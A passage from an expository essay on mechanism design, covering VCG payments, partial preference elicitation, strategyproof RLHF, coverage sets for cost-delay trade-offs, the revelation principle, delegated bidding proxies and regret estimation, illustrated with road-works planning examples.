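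The authority always charges the highest amount consistent with the others' honest answers, so a lying agent never pays less than the true VCG charge for the plan it obtains. It therefore cannot do better than under an exact VCG mechanism. Compared with an exact mechanism, an honest agent may lose at most δ from the plan and at most ε from the charge.

For example, A and B compete for one slot, and the authority knows only ranges for their profits. A's lies between 90 and 110.

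| B's range | Slot goes to | Regret δ | A's charge | Payment uncertainty ε | Limit on gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 95 | A | 5 | 95 | 15 | 20 |
| 80 to 85 | A | 0 | 85 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, A may earn 90 and pay 95, so an honest agent can lose up to δ by taking part. Asking B one more question improves both the plan and the charge. Hyafil and Boutilier argue for choosing questions to improve both instead of settling the plan first. Crowley also describes a version that chooses questions to directly reduce the possible gain from lying.

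This limit depends only on amounts that the authority can calculate from the answers, unlike the limit of 2δ + ε for inexact reports, but the authority has to trust the ranges. An agent that does not know its own profit may give a range that does not contain it.

The calculation can be hard. With a library of a thousand timetables, the authority compares about a million ordered pairs and finds the worst case for each. Without a library, it must search over reward functions and rival policies at the same time, which is harder than ordinary planning. Crowley notes that the problem is easier if utility splits into parts that each involve only a few features.

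In *Mechanism Design with Partial Revelation*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2007) consider agents who report once, stating only which of several ranges their type falls into. An older theorem rules out dominant strategies in their general model, and they show that requiring only Bayes-Nash equilibrium does not avoid the impossibility. They instead divide the types into ranges that keep both the gain from lying and the loss of welfare below known limits. The impossibility cannot extend to the auction that asked Alice and Bob one yes-or-no question each, because each bidder's private information there was a single number.

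Hyafil's doctoral thesis, *Mechanism Design with Partial Revelation* (2008), traces the difficulty to the planner's choice of outcome. Most proofs of truthfulness assume that this choice is optimal, but it generally isn't when the planner knows only part of the preferences.

Machine learning could help choose the questions. A model trained on a contractor's values for fifty timetables can predict the contractor's values for the other 950, so the authority can ask next about those with the highest predicted values. But if the authority uses these predictions to plan or set charges, it can't put a limit on regret unless it knows the model's largest error. Even if it uses only actual answers for the final choice, a contractor's early answers influence which timetables the authority asks about, and therefore which it can choose. Because the range then depends on the reports, VCG payments do not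 guarantee honesty.

### Comparisons have no price

Many people can say which of two plans they prefer but not by how much. Such comparisons are not enough to calculate VCG payments, which depend on the size of the difference. A ranks plan X above plan Y whether X is worth 7 thousand or 70 thousand euros more to it.

Adding money to the comparison solves this problem. The authority can ask A whether it prefers X alone or Y plus 5,000 euros. Each answer limits the possible difference in value between X and Y, and the regret method can use these limits directly.

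Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a common way to train language models, relies on comparisons without money. People called labelers say which of two responses they prefer, and a program estimates a reward function from their choices. It usually assumes that labelers are somewhat inconsistent and choose an option whose reward is higher by Δ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

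A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Repeated choices therefore reveal how strong a preference is, but only relative to how inconsistently the labeler chooses. Two residents who would both pay 300 euros for quiet nights can get different estimates because one answers more carelessly.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what a planner can achieve with such comparisons if it cannot pay anyone. Each labeler wants the final policy to suit their own preferences, and compares a fixed set of examples either honestly or according to a false reward function.

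One of their examples has two labelers and two actions. The first action is worth 1/2 to each labeler. The second is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2. A program that maximises total reward picks the first. But labeler 1 can pretend to dislike the feature that labeler 2 values, which lowers labeler 1's reported value for the first action to 0. The reported totals are then 1/2 for the first action and 3/4 for the second, so the program picks the second. Labeler 1 gains 1/4, and total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

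Kleine Buening and colleagues show that for one existing method, a single dishonest labeler can reduce welfare from nearly its maximum to nearly zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

Preventing all such lies can also reduce welfare. With k labelers, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, one that makes honesty a dominant strategy, can guarantee at most 1/k of the optimal welfare. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that the method must either always follow one particular labeler or only ever choose between two fixed options. Welfare is low in the first case if the other labelers want the opposite, and in the second if both options are nearly worthless.

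If rewards are never negative, following one of the k labelers chosen at random already guarantees, on average, at least 1/k of the group's best possible total reward. The chosen labeler gets their favourite policy, which is worth at least as much to them as the policy that is best for the group.

The guarantee holds even for a planner that has learned every reward function perfectly, so more data would not improve it. The loss comes from the lack of payments. If the planner could learn the labelers' values in euros and charge the labelers, a VCG mechanism would achieve the full welfare.

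### The median rule and its assumptions

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues give up exact truthfulness and assume that each reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their program estimates every labeler's weights, takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data.

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. If three people put weights of 2, 5 and 9 on a feature, the median is 5. If the person with 9 reported 100 instead, the median would still be 5, but the average would rise from about 5.3 to 35.7.

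This alone does not prevent manipulation when there are several features, because a labeler might accept a worse result on one to get a better one on another. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the policies' average feature values form a box, so the planner can set each feature independently. With perfect estimates, their rule amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature should be as high or low as possible. It is truthful for the same reason as the weekly vote on which carriageway to close.

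With estimated weights, a labeler can gain an amount proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. It also depends on how well the comparisons cover all policies, including bad ones, because a lie might lead to any of them. The loss of welfare, apart from constants, logarithms and coverage, is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

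With 10 features and 100 labelers, the first term is about 0.32. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would require ten million comparisons from each labeler. The limit may be far too pessimistic, but it guarantees little for a realistic number of comparisons.

The first term shrinks with more labelers only if the median weight approaches the average. The analysis assumes the labelers' weights come from a ball centred on zero. In a lopsided population, the median may not approach the average. If two thirds of residents have a weight of −1 on night work and one third have a weight of 10, the average is about 2.7 but the median is −1, no matter how many residents take part.

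Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the results to MDPs under the same box assumption. This assumption excludes many planning problems. If the achievable combinations of cost and delay formed a box, one policy would have both the lowest cost and the shortest delay, but on real roads the authority usually has to pay more to finish sooner.

### Leaving the weights open

An authority that faces such a trade-off may not know how much it would give up for speed until it sees the possible plans. It can compute a coverage set and then choose from it. If its utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, it needs a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights.

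Suppose three plans have value vectors (cost, delay) of (−10, −2), (−6, −5) and (−3, −12), with cost in millions of euros and delay in hundreds of thousands of hours. If the weight on cost is w and the weight on delay is 1 − w, their values are:

| Plan | Value vector | Weighted value | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | (−10, −2) | −2 − 8w | w below 3/7 |
| medium | (−6, −5) | −5 − w | w between 3/7 and 0.7 |
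| slow | (−3, −12) | −12 + 9w | w above 0.7 |

Moving from medium to fast costs 4 million euros and saves 300,000 hours, or about 13.30 euros for each hour saved. Moving from slow to medium costs about 4.30 euros for each hour saved. An authority that values an hour at 10 euros should choose the medium plan.

A fourth plan with the vector (−8, −4) is cheaper than the fast plan and quicker than the medium one, but it isn't optimal for any weight. An authority with a budget of 8 million would still prefer it to the other three. If only the average over many seasons matters, the authority could do better by tossing a coin between the fast and medium plans each season, which averages (−8, −3.5). Rădulescu and colleagues use the same idea to build a wider set of random policies from a convex coverage set.

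In the highway problem of Scharpff and colleagues, only the authority's weights can be left unspecified. The cost in each value vector includes the contractors' private costs, so without exact reports of those costs, the authority does not know which plans belong in the coverage set or what trade-offs those plans offer.

### Weights chosen after seeing the reports

Rădulescu and colleagues write that a road authority can balance cost and delay afterwards because a truthful mechanism exists for every weighting. This is correct for any weight w above zero that does not depend on the reports. The authority minimises the total cost plus λ times the delay, where λ = (1 − w)/w is the price of delay. This rule is an affine maximiser whose delay term is a boost that contractors cannot influence, so VCG payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

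But a collection of truthful mechanisms does not remain truthful if the reports help decide which one the authority uses. Suppose the fast plan would cost contractor A 6 million euros and the other contractors 4 million, while the medium and slow plans don't need A. The authority chooses the quickest plan in the coverage set with a total cost of at most 8 million. It then sets the payments using the midpoint of the range of weights for which that plan is best.

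If A is honest, the fast plan costs 10 million, which is too much, so the authority chooses the medium plan and A earns nothing. If A reports a cost of 4 million, the fast plan seems to cost 8 million and the authority chooses it. With the false report, the fast plan is best for every w below 0.6, so the authority sets w to 0.3 and λ to 7/3.

Without A, the best plan at this price would be the medium one, costing 6 + 5λ. Under the fast plan, the other contractors' cost and the delay come to 4 + 2λ. The authority pays A the difference of 2 + 3λ, which is 9 million euros, so A makes a profit of 3 million by lying.

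A's lie was profitable because it changed how much the authority was willing to pay for speed. It would have failed with a fixed weight. If w had been 0.5 from the start, λ would have been 1, and A would have received 5 million for work that cost it 6 million.

The authority can avoid this by writing down its weight before it opens the reports. If it first wants to see what kinds of trade-off are possible, it can compute a coverage set from invented costs. Last year's reports are less suitable, because a contractor could have lied then to influence this year's weight.

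The authority's preferences need not be linear in delay. It could fix any function of each plan's delay in advance, such as one that adds a large penalty above 500,000 hours, and VCG payments would still give contractors no reason to misreport if the planner found the exact optimum. But the authority has to count the contractors' total costs euro for euro. With a ceiling on reported costs, as in the example, a contractor's payment is no longer tied to the authority's goal.

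### Approximate coverage sets

Exact coverage sets can be very large, so an authority may accept a smaller set that comes within ε of the best weighted value for every weight w. An agent might then gain up to ε/w by lying, even if the authority fixed its weight in advance. Dividing by w converts the loss in weighted value into money. With money measured in millions of euros and ε equal to 0.1, the limit is 200,000 euros if w is 0.5 and 1 million euros if w is 0.1.

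In the example with three plans, the medium plan beats both others by at most about 1.12, when w is 10/17, so an algorithm with ε set to 1.2 could leave it out of the set. A contractor that earns most under the medium plan could then understate its costs to get the plan included. At that weight, the contractor could gain up to 1.9 million euros.

This risk arises because the authority builds the set from the reports. If it fixes the set before any reports arrive, as with the library of timetables, leaving out good plans reduces welfare but gives nobody a reason to lie.

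The authority can do this when everyone knows the value vectors and only the agents' preferences are private. For example, engineers may be able to predict the noise and delay of each plan, but not how much residents and hauliers care about them. If every agent's utility in euros is a weighted sum of noise and delay, so is the total for any group of agents. An exact convex coverage set therefore contains the plan with the highest welfare. It also contains, for each agent, the plan that would be best for all the others, which the authority needs to calculate the charges.

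With three plans in the set, each agent has to state only two differences in value. These must still be exact amounts of money, but agents no longer need to state a utility function for plans that cannot be best. The survey's second condition is much less demanding here because planning comes before reporting.

### Has anyone answered the survey's question?

Rădulescu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one has explored whether a mechanism could still make agents truthful when each agent's value vector is common knowledge but the preferences are partly unknown. Such a mechanism might actively ask the agents questions.

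Existing tools suffice for small problems with agents who can put a price on each plan. The authority can join all the agents' vectors into one long vector, compute a coverage set and then ask about the plans in it. If it asks until it knows the best plan and the exact VCG payments, honesty is an ex post equilibrium. If it stops earlier, regret limits the gain from lying. However, with thirty agents and two objectives per agent, the joined vector has sixty entries, and the coverage set may be far too large to compute.

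For such problems, the authority would have to ask questions while it searches for plans, so that the answers narrow the search. Rădulescu and colleagues expect this kind of interaction to become important, but warn that the best plan for one agent can, for another agent, be worse in every respect than some other plan. That makes it difficult to discard plans before knowing the agents' preferences.

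The median rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) limits the gain from lying in an MDP, but it uses a fixed list of comparisons and cannot handle a trade-off between cost and delay. In *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) train agents with different private preferences over several objectives. Their program has access to every agent's preferences during training, but a mechanism would have to obtain them from agents who may lie.

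Neither study provides a planner that chooses its own questions, handles large sequential problems and has a proven limit on what agents can gain by answering falsely. The answer to the question is therefore yes for problems small enough to plan in advance, but these two studies leave it open for the complex problems the survey refers to.

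## Whether giving up exact truthfulness avoids the costs

An authority that can meet neither requirement could let contractors report whatever suits them and judge the mechanism by the plans it produces. Many sellers already work this way. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so no bidder wants to bid its full value. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, point out that most auctions used in practice can be manipulated, and that the US Treasury was already selling bills at the winners' own bids in 1929.

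### The revelation principle

The standard reply is the revelation principle, by which a truthful mechanism can achieve whatever another mechanism achieves in equilibrium when agents lie. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain this by adding an interface between the agents and the original mechanism. Each agent reports its true type to the interface, which computes the false report that would serve that agent best and submits it. The agent therefore has no reason to lie to the interface, and the outcome is the same as before.

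Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. In a truthful version, the bidders report their values, and the mechanism halves them and runs the same auction. A bidder with a value of 80 ends up with a bid of 40 in both versions.

By the revelation principle, lying cannot lead to a better equilibrium outcome than the best truthful mechanism. But the principle ignores the work it takes to reach that outcome. An interface can make even a greedy planner truthful, at least in the Bayes-Nash sense, if somebody can calculate the equilibrium. In the two-slot problem, contractor A's best report depends on how likely C is to bid, so the interface has to know that probability. It also has to predict how B will lie.

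Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, lists what the construction assumes is available: the equilibrium, knowledge of the agents' likely types and payoffs, a trusted party to run the interface, and a channel that can carry a full type. No one knows a polynomial-time method for computing equilibria in general. Agents also still have to report their preferences exactly, because the interface requires a full type. In an auction with rising prices, a contractor only has to decide whether to stay in, but to use the interface it must report its exact value.

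In 2004 the two researchers who had described the interface published a criticism of the principle on computational grounds, because it assumes that the centre, here the road authority, can do the agents' computing for them and that communication is free. They constructed problems in which running the best truthful mechanism is NP-complete for the centre, while a non-truthful mechanism leaves the hard computation to an agent. Compared with the truthful mechanism, the outcome is just as good if the agent solves the problem and better for the centre if the agent fails.

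The greedy planner also leaves some of the planning to the contractors, but if C bids, the plan is worse when A falsely reports 7 instead of 10. Shifting planning to the agents helps only if they know enough to do it well.

Agents who act after they report can also deviate through their actions. A contractor might claim a crew of ten to win an early slot and then send five people. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, proves a revelation principle for such problems. The mechanism has to make honest reporting and following its instructions optimal together, because an agent can misreport and then also disobey.

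### Telling the truth to one's own software

Some agents already use a kind of interface, as when advertisers describe their goals to bidding programs or people give tasks to language models. Dube calls such a program a proxy and asks when its user should tell it the truth.

A proxy π_i turns a user's report into a message to the mechanism, such as a bid. Its reach is the set of messages that some report would make it send. Let U_i(m | θ_i) be the user's expected utility from message m when the user's true type is θ_i. Dube defines the proxy's within-range regret as

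$$W_i(\theta_i) = \max_{m \in \text{Reach}_i} U_i(m \mid \theta_i) - U_i(\pi_i(\theta_i) \mid \theta_i)$$

This is the most the user can gain by misreporting, because the user can change the report to make the proxy send any message within reach, but no other. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal if and only if the proxy responds to it with the best message within reach.

Suppose a proxy bids whatever value its user reports, against one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. In a second-price auction, the proxy's within-range regret is zero. In a first-price auction, a user with a value of 200 who reports it honestly gains nothing, because winning means paying the full 200. If the user reports 100 instead, the proxy wins a third of the time at a profit of 100, for an average gain of about 33.

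The theorem assumes that the proxy is a fixed rule, that the platform follows its published procedure, that types come from a known distribution, and that other users are honest with their own proxies. It does not assume that the proxy serves its user well. For example, a proxy that always bids zero is useless, but it has no within-range regret because no report changes its bid.

Within these limits, the condition resembles the one for maximal-in-range planners, in that the mechanism must respond to a truthful report with the best choice available through any report. Delegation moves this optimisation from the authority's planner to each user's proxy, but the user still has to describe its type.

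Dube also tested 25 language models as bidders in a first-price auction against the same kind of rival. Without telling the models, Dube reduced every bid above 40 to 40 plus 0.4 times the excess. For a user who values the item at 200, the best bid is 100, but the reduction turns it into 64. A user who reports 200 truthfully then gains about 29 on average instead of 33. If the proxy bids half the reported value, the user can get the best bid of 100 by reporting 380, because the proxy then submits 190 and the reduction turns that into 100.

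Users gained from misreporting with all 25 models, by between 2.2 and 5.8 on average across five true values. The imposed reduction created this incentive, and most of the models bid sensibly, so the result is little evidence about their loyalty. When a hard limit of 40 replaced the reduction, honesty became optimal with every model, but users could no longer obtain the bid they wanted. Dube proves more generally that honesty cannot be optimal if a restriction moves the honest user's bid away from the best bid but leaves the best bid within reach.

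### Giving the planner a second chance

A proxy decides for its user how to lie. Nisan and Ronen instead let an agent tell the truth and hand over its idea for a lie separately, so that the mechanism can check whether the lie would help. Their second-chance mechanism works as follows:

1. The authority publishes its planner and a time limit for each appeal.
2. Each agent submits a report and an appeal, which is a program that takes everybody's reports and returns a different set of reports to try.
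3. The authority runs the planner on the original reports and on the set that each appeal returns.
4. It compares the resulting plans using the original reports and carries out the one with the highest reported welfare.
5. It calculates VCG payments for that plan, with a benchmark for each agent that the agent's own report and appeal cannot affect.

In the two-slot problem, A can report its true profit of 10 and submit the appeal "try 7 for A". The authority then keeps whichever plan is better.

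| Contractors | Welfare from honest reports | Welfare from A's appeal | Plan carried out | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10 | 18 | B, then A | 10 |
| A, B, C | 19 | 17 | A, then C | 2 |

A gets the better result in both cases without guessing whether C will bid. If A had lied in its report, it could have made the plan worse, and the authority would have compared the alternatives using a false value for A.

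Nisan and Ronen call the resulting guarantee feasible truthfulness. They represent an agent's knowledge as a revision function, which lists combinations of the other agents' reports and appeals, along with the submission the agent would choose in response to each. A submission is feasibly truthful if its report is true and, for every combination on the list, it does at least as well as the listed response. The agent therefore knows of no better submission, although one may exist.

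They prove that such a submission exists if the agent has studied the planner but not the other agents' possible appeals, and the time limit is long enough. The agent uses what it knows to write an appeal that, for any reports by the others, computes the lie the agent would have told and tries it. The authority then has at least the plans it would have had to choose from if the agent had lied, and it compares them using the agent's true values.

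An agent that knows more about other agents' appeals might still gain by lying, because a false report could cause one of those appeals to produce a better plan. Nisan and Ronen extend their theorem to agents that have studied a limited number of possible appeals, but the authority must then allow much more computing time. If planning for n agents takes on the order of n^d steps, each appeal may need on the order of n^(2d) steps.

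Nisan and Ronen's earlier theorem about VCG payments still holds under feasible truthfulness. Honest submissions form an ex post equilibrium only if the final plan is the best one in the planner's range. The authority gives up a guarantee about all possible lies for one about the lies that agents can find. In 2007 Nisan and Ronen stressed that nobody had tested the method and that experiments should check whether agents are honest.

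### When the object to improve is a policy

Nisan and Ronen also mention a variant in which agents submit planning programs instead of alternative reports. This would suit an MDP. In the example with two adjacent stretches of road, the authority's best-response planner stopped at a plan with both contractors in week 1. A could submit a program that also tries moving both to week 2, a change that would raise welfare from 10 to 18 thousand euros. A finished policy would be less useful, because A does not know the others' costs when it submits.

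The authority no longer has to find an optimal policy, but it has to evaluate the policies it receives. With thirty contractors, it would compare up to 31 policies and calculate what each is worth to each contractor. On a large network, it would have to estimate these values by simulation. Errors matter more here than with a fixed library because contractors can search for policies whose value the simulation overestimates. Under VCG payments, a contractor receives more money when the policy's estimated value to the others is higher, so it could profit by submitting a policy that looks good for them only because the simulation leaves out rain.

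The guarantee also covers only one round of submissions. If contractors submit new reports and appeals every week, the value of this week's plan depends on appeals that nobody has written yet. To use Nisan and Ronen's argument, an authority would have to collect all the programs at the start and choose one complete policy, including its rules for bad weather.

The second-chance mechanism also needs exact preferences. It compares policies by reported welfare, so a contractor that misjudges its costs can still make the authority choose the wrong policy. Ronen extended the method to agents who cannot communicate their full valuations, but the comparison still depends on the accuracy of the values they provide.

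### Lies that are hard to compute

Another proposal leaves it possible to gain by lying but makes profitable lies hard to compute. Nisan and Ronen cite work on elections by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick as an example. This approach relies on a proof that finding a profitable lie is hard, unlike the argument that finding one may take more computing time than the gain is worth.

Nisan and Ronen object that, as far as they know, such proofs concern only the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if an algorithm that solved every case of it quickly could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. A problem can meet this definition even if many of its cases are easy, so a road authority might face an easy case every year.

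An agent can also profit from lying without finding the best lie. Finding a best response to a VCG-based mechanism can be as hard as finding the best plan in the planner's range, but in the two-slot problem with only A and B bidding, A gains 8 thousand euros with any report below 8. Dube shows that computing a user's exact gain from misreporting is #P-hard in general, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. In Dube's experiment, though, trying 25 reports was enough to find a profitable one for every language model.

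Conitzer and Sandholm add that once an expert has written a program for strategic reporting, any number of agents can copy it. Hardness therefore offers little protection in a market where most agents use software, unless the cases that occur in practice are provably hard.

### Measuring the gain from lying

If nobody can prove that agents gain little by lying, the authority could try to measure how much they gain. An agent's regret in a particular case is the most it could have gained by changing its report while everyone else's stayed the same. If regret were at most ε in every case, the mechanism would be ε-truthful, but researchers who train neural networks to design auctions estimate average regret over a sample of cases.

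For each bidder, a program starts with several random false reports. It changes each one step by step in the direction that raises the bidder's utility fastest, a method called gradient ascent, and keeps the best. The result is a lie that works, so apart from sampling error it can only underestimate the true regret. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, checked how large this error was for several networks. The results below are for three bidders and ten items, with every value between 0 and 1:

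| Network | Random starts | Steps per start | Regret with original search | Regret with new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

For RegretFormer, the new search found about 71 times as much regret. RegretFormer also had the highest revenue, 6.18 compared with about 5.5 for the others, but that figure means little if bidders have so much reason to lie.

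You et al. first searched for the best lie about each item separately, trying 1,000 values while keeping the bids on the other items honest. They then used these lies as starting points for gradient ascent. For ALGnet, the best lie about a single item already gained 0.00217 on average, so the original estimate of 0.00156 was too low. In the largest setting, the new search took 1.2 hours to reach about the same regret as an intensive random search that took 217 hours. With ten items, however, neither search rules out a better lie.

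A planner that chooses among separate policies can be even harder to test. In the two-slot problem with only A and B bidding, A nets 2 for every report above 8 and 10 for every report below it. Gradient ascent from 9 or 12 would never move, because small changes to the report don't change what A nets. A random start below 8 would find the lie at once, but such a lucky start becomes unlikely when a report has many numbers. If a lie works only when each of 30 numbers falls in the right half of its range, a random start succeeds about once in a billion attempts.

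Testing also requires running the planner many times. A search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps per start needs about two million runs for one agent in one case. At one second per run, that takes about 23 days, and the authority would have to repeat the search for many agents and cases.

Statistical theory can bound the gap between an average over sampled cases and the average over all cases. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) gives such bounds for agents whose rivals report honestly, and Pieroth and Sandholm extend them to rivals who bid strategically. But taking more samples does not correct the error from a search that misses the best lie in each one.

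Pieroth and Sandholm therefore also bound the error of the search, which tests a grid of alternative bids. A grid can miss a large gain because a bidder's utility jumps when its bid passes the highest rival bid. Their guarantee requires these jumps to be spread out, so that only a few of the sampled auctions have one in any small region. They prove that the jumps are spread out in several kinds of auction, under conditions on the distribution of bidders' values and on how quickly bids change with those values.

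Their limits apply to gains averaged over the other agents' types, not to every possible combination of reports, so they cannot establish approximate truthfulness in dominant strategies. Guarantees are even harder to obtain for problems with several stages. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) states that they are very hard to obtain without restricting the agents' strategies, and it considers only strategies in which a small change in an agent's information causes a proportionally small change in its action. A planner may violate the corresponding condition by switching to a completely different policy after a tiny change in a report.

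Measured regret is more useful for rejecting a mechanism than for approving one, because a single profitable lie proves that honesty is not always optimal, while failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. To test the mechanism, the authority also needs a realistic distribution of preferences, which it may not have if agents cannot state their own.

### Negotiating over a coverage set

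Agents who cannot put a price on every policy may still be able to choose between a few. For agents with individual utility functions, Rădulescu and colleagues suggest negotiating over a coverage set as another way to settle on a policy. Negotiation needs no payments or complete utility functions. For example, a haulier can reject a timetable without saying how many euros it would lose.

The authority still has to compute the set, preferably before anyone states their preferences. A patient choosing a treatment alone from such a set has nobody to deceive, but several people who have to share one policy have reasons to misstate what they want.

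Suppose a haulier and a group of residents have to agree on one of three plans. If they fail, the works do not go ahead, which is worth nothing to either side. Their true values, in thousands of euros, are:

| Plan | Haulier | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| medium | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| slow | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The medium plan has the highest welfare. But the haulier can claim to prefer no agreement to the medium or slow plan. If the residents believe this, they accept the fast plan, and the haulier gains 3,000 euros at their expense. The residents can make the same kind of claim in favour of the slow plan. If both sides stick to their claims, they reach no agreement and get nothing.

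A better negotiation procedure cannot remove this problem entirely. If agents may rank the plans in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again, so a truthful deterministic rule without payments must follow one agent or choose between only two plans. By the revelation principle, the same limits apply to any negotiation in which every agent has a dominant strategy, because an interface that followed those strategies on the agents' behalf would be a truthful rule. Payments could make honesty worthwhile again, but the haulier and the residents would then have to say how much each plan is worth to them.
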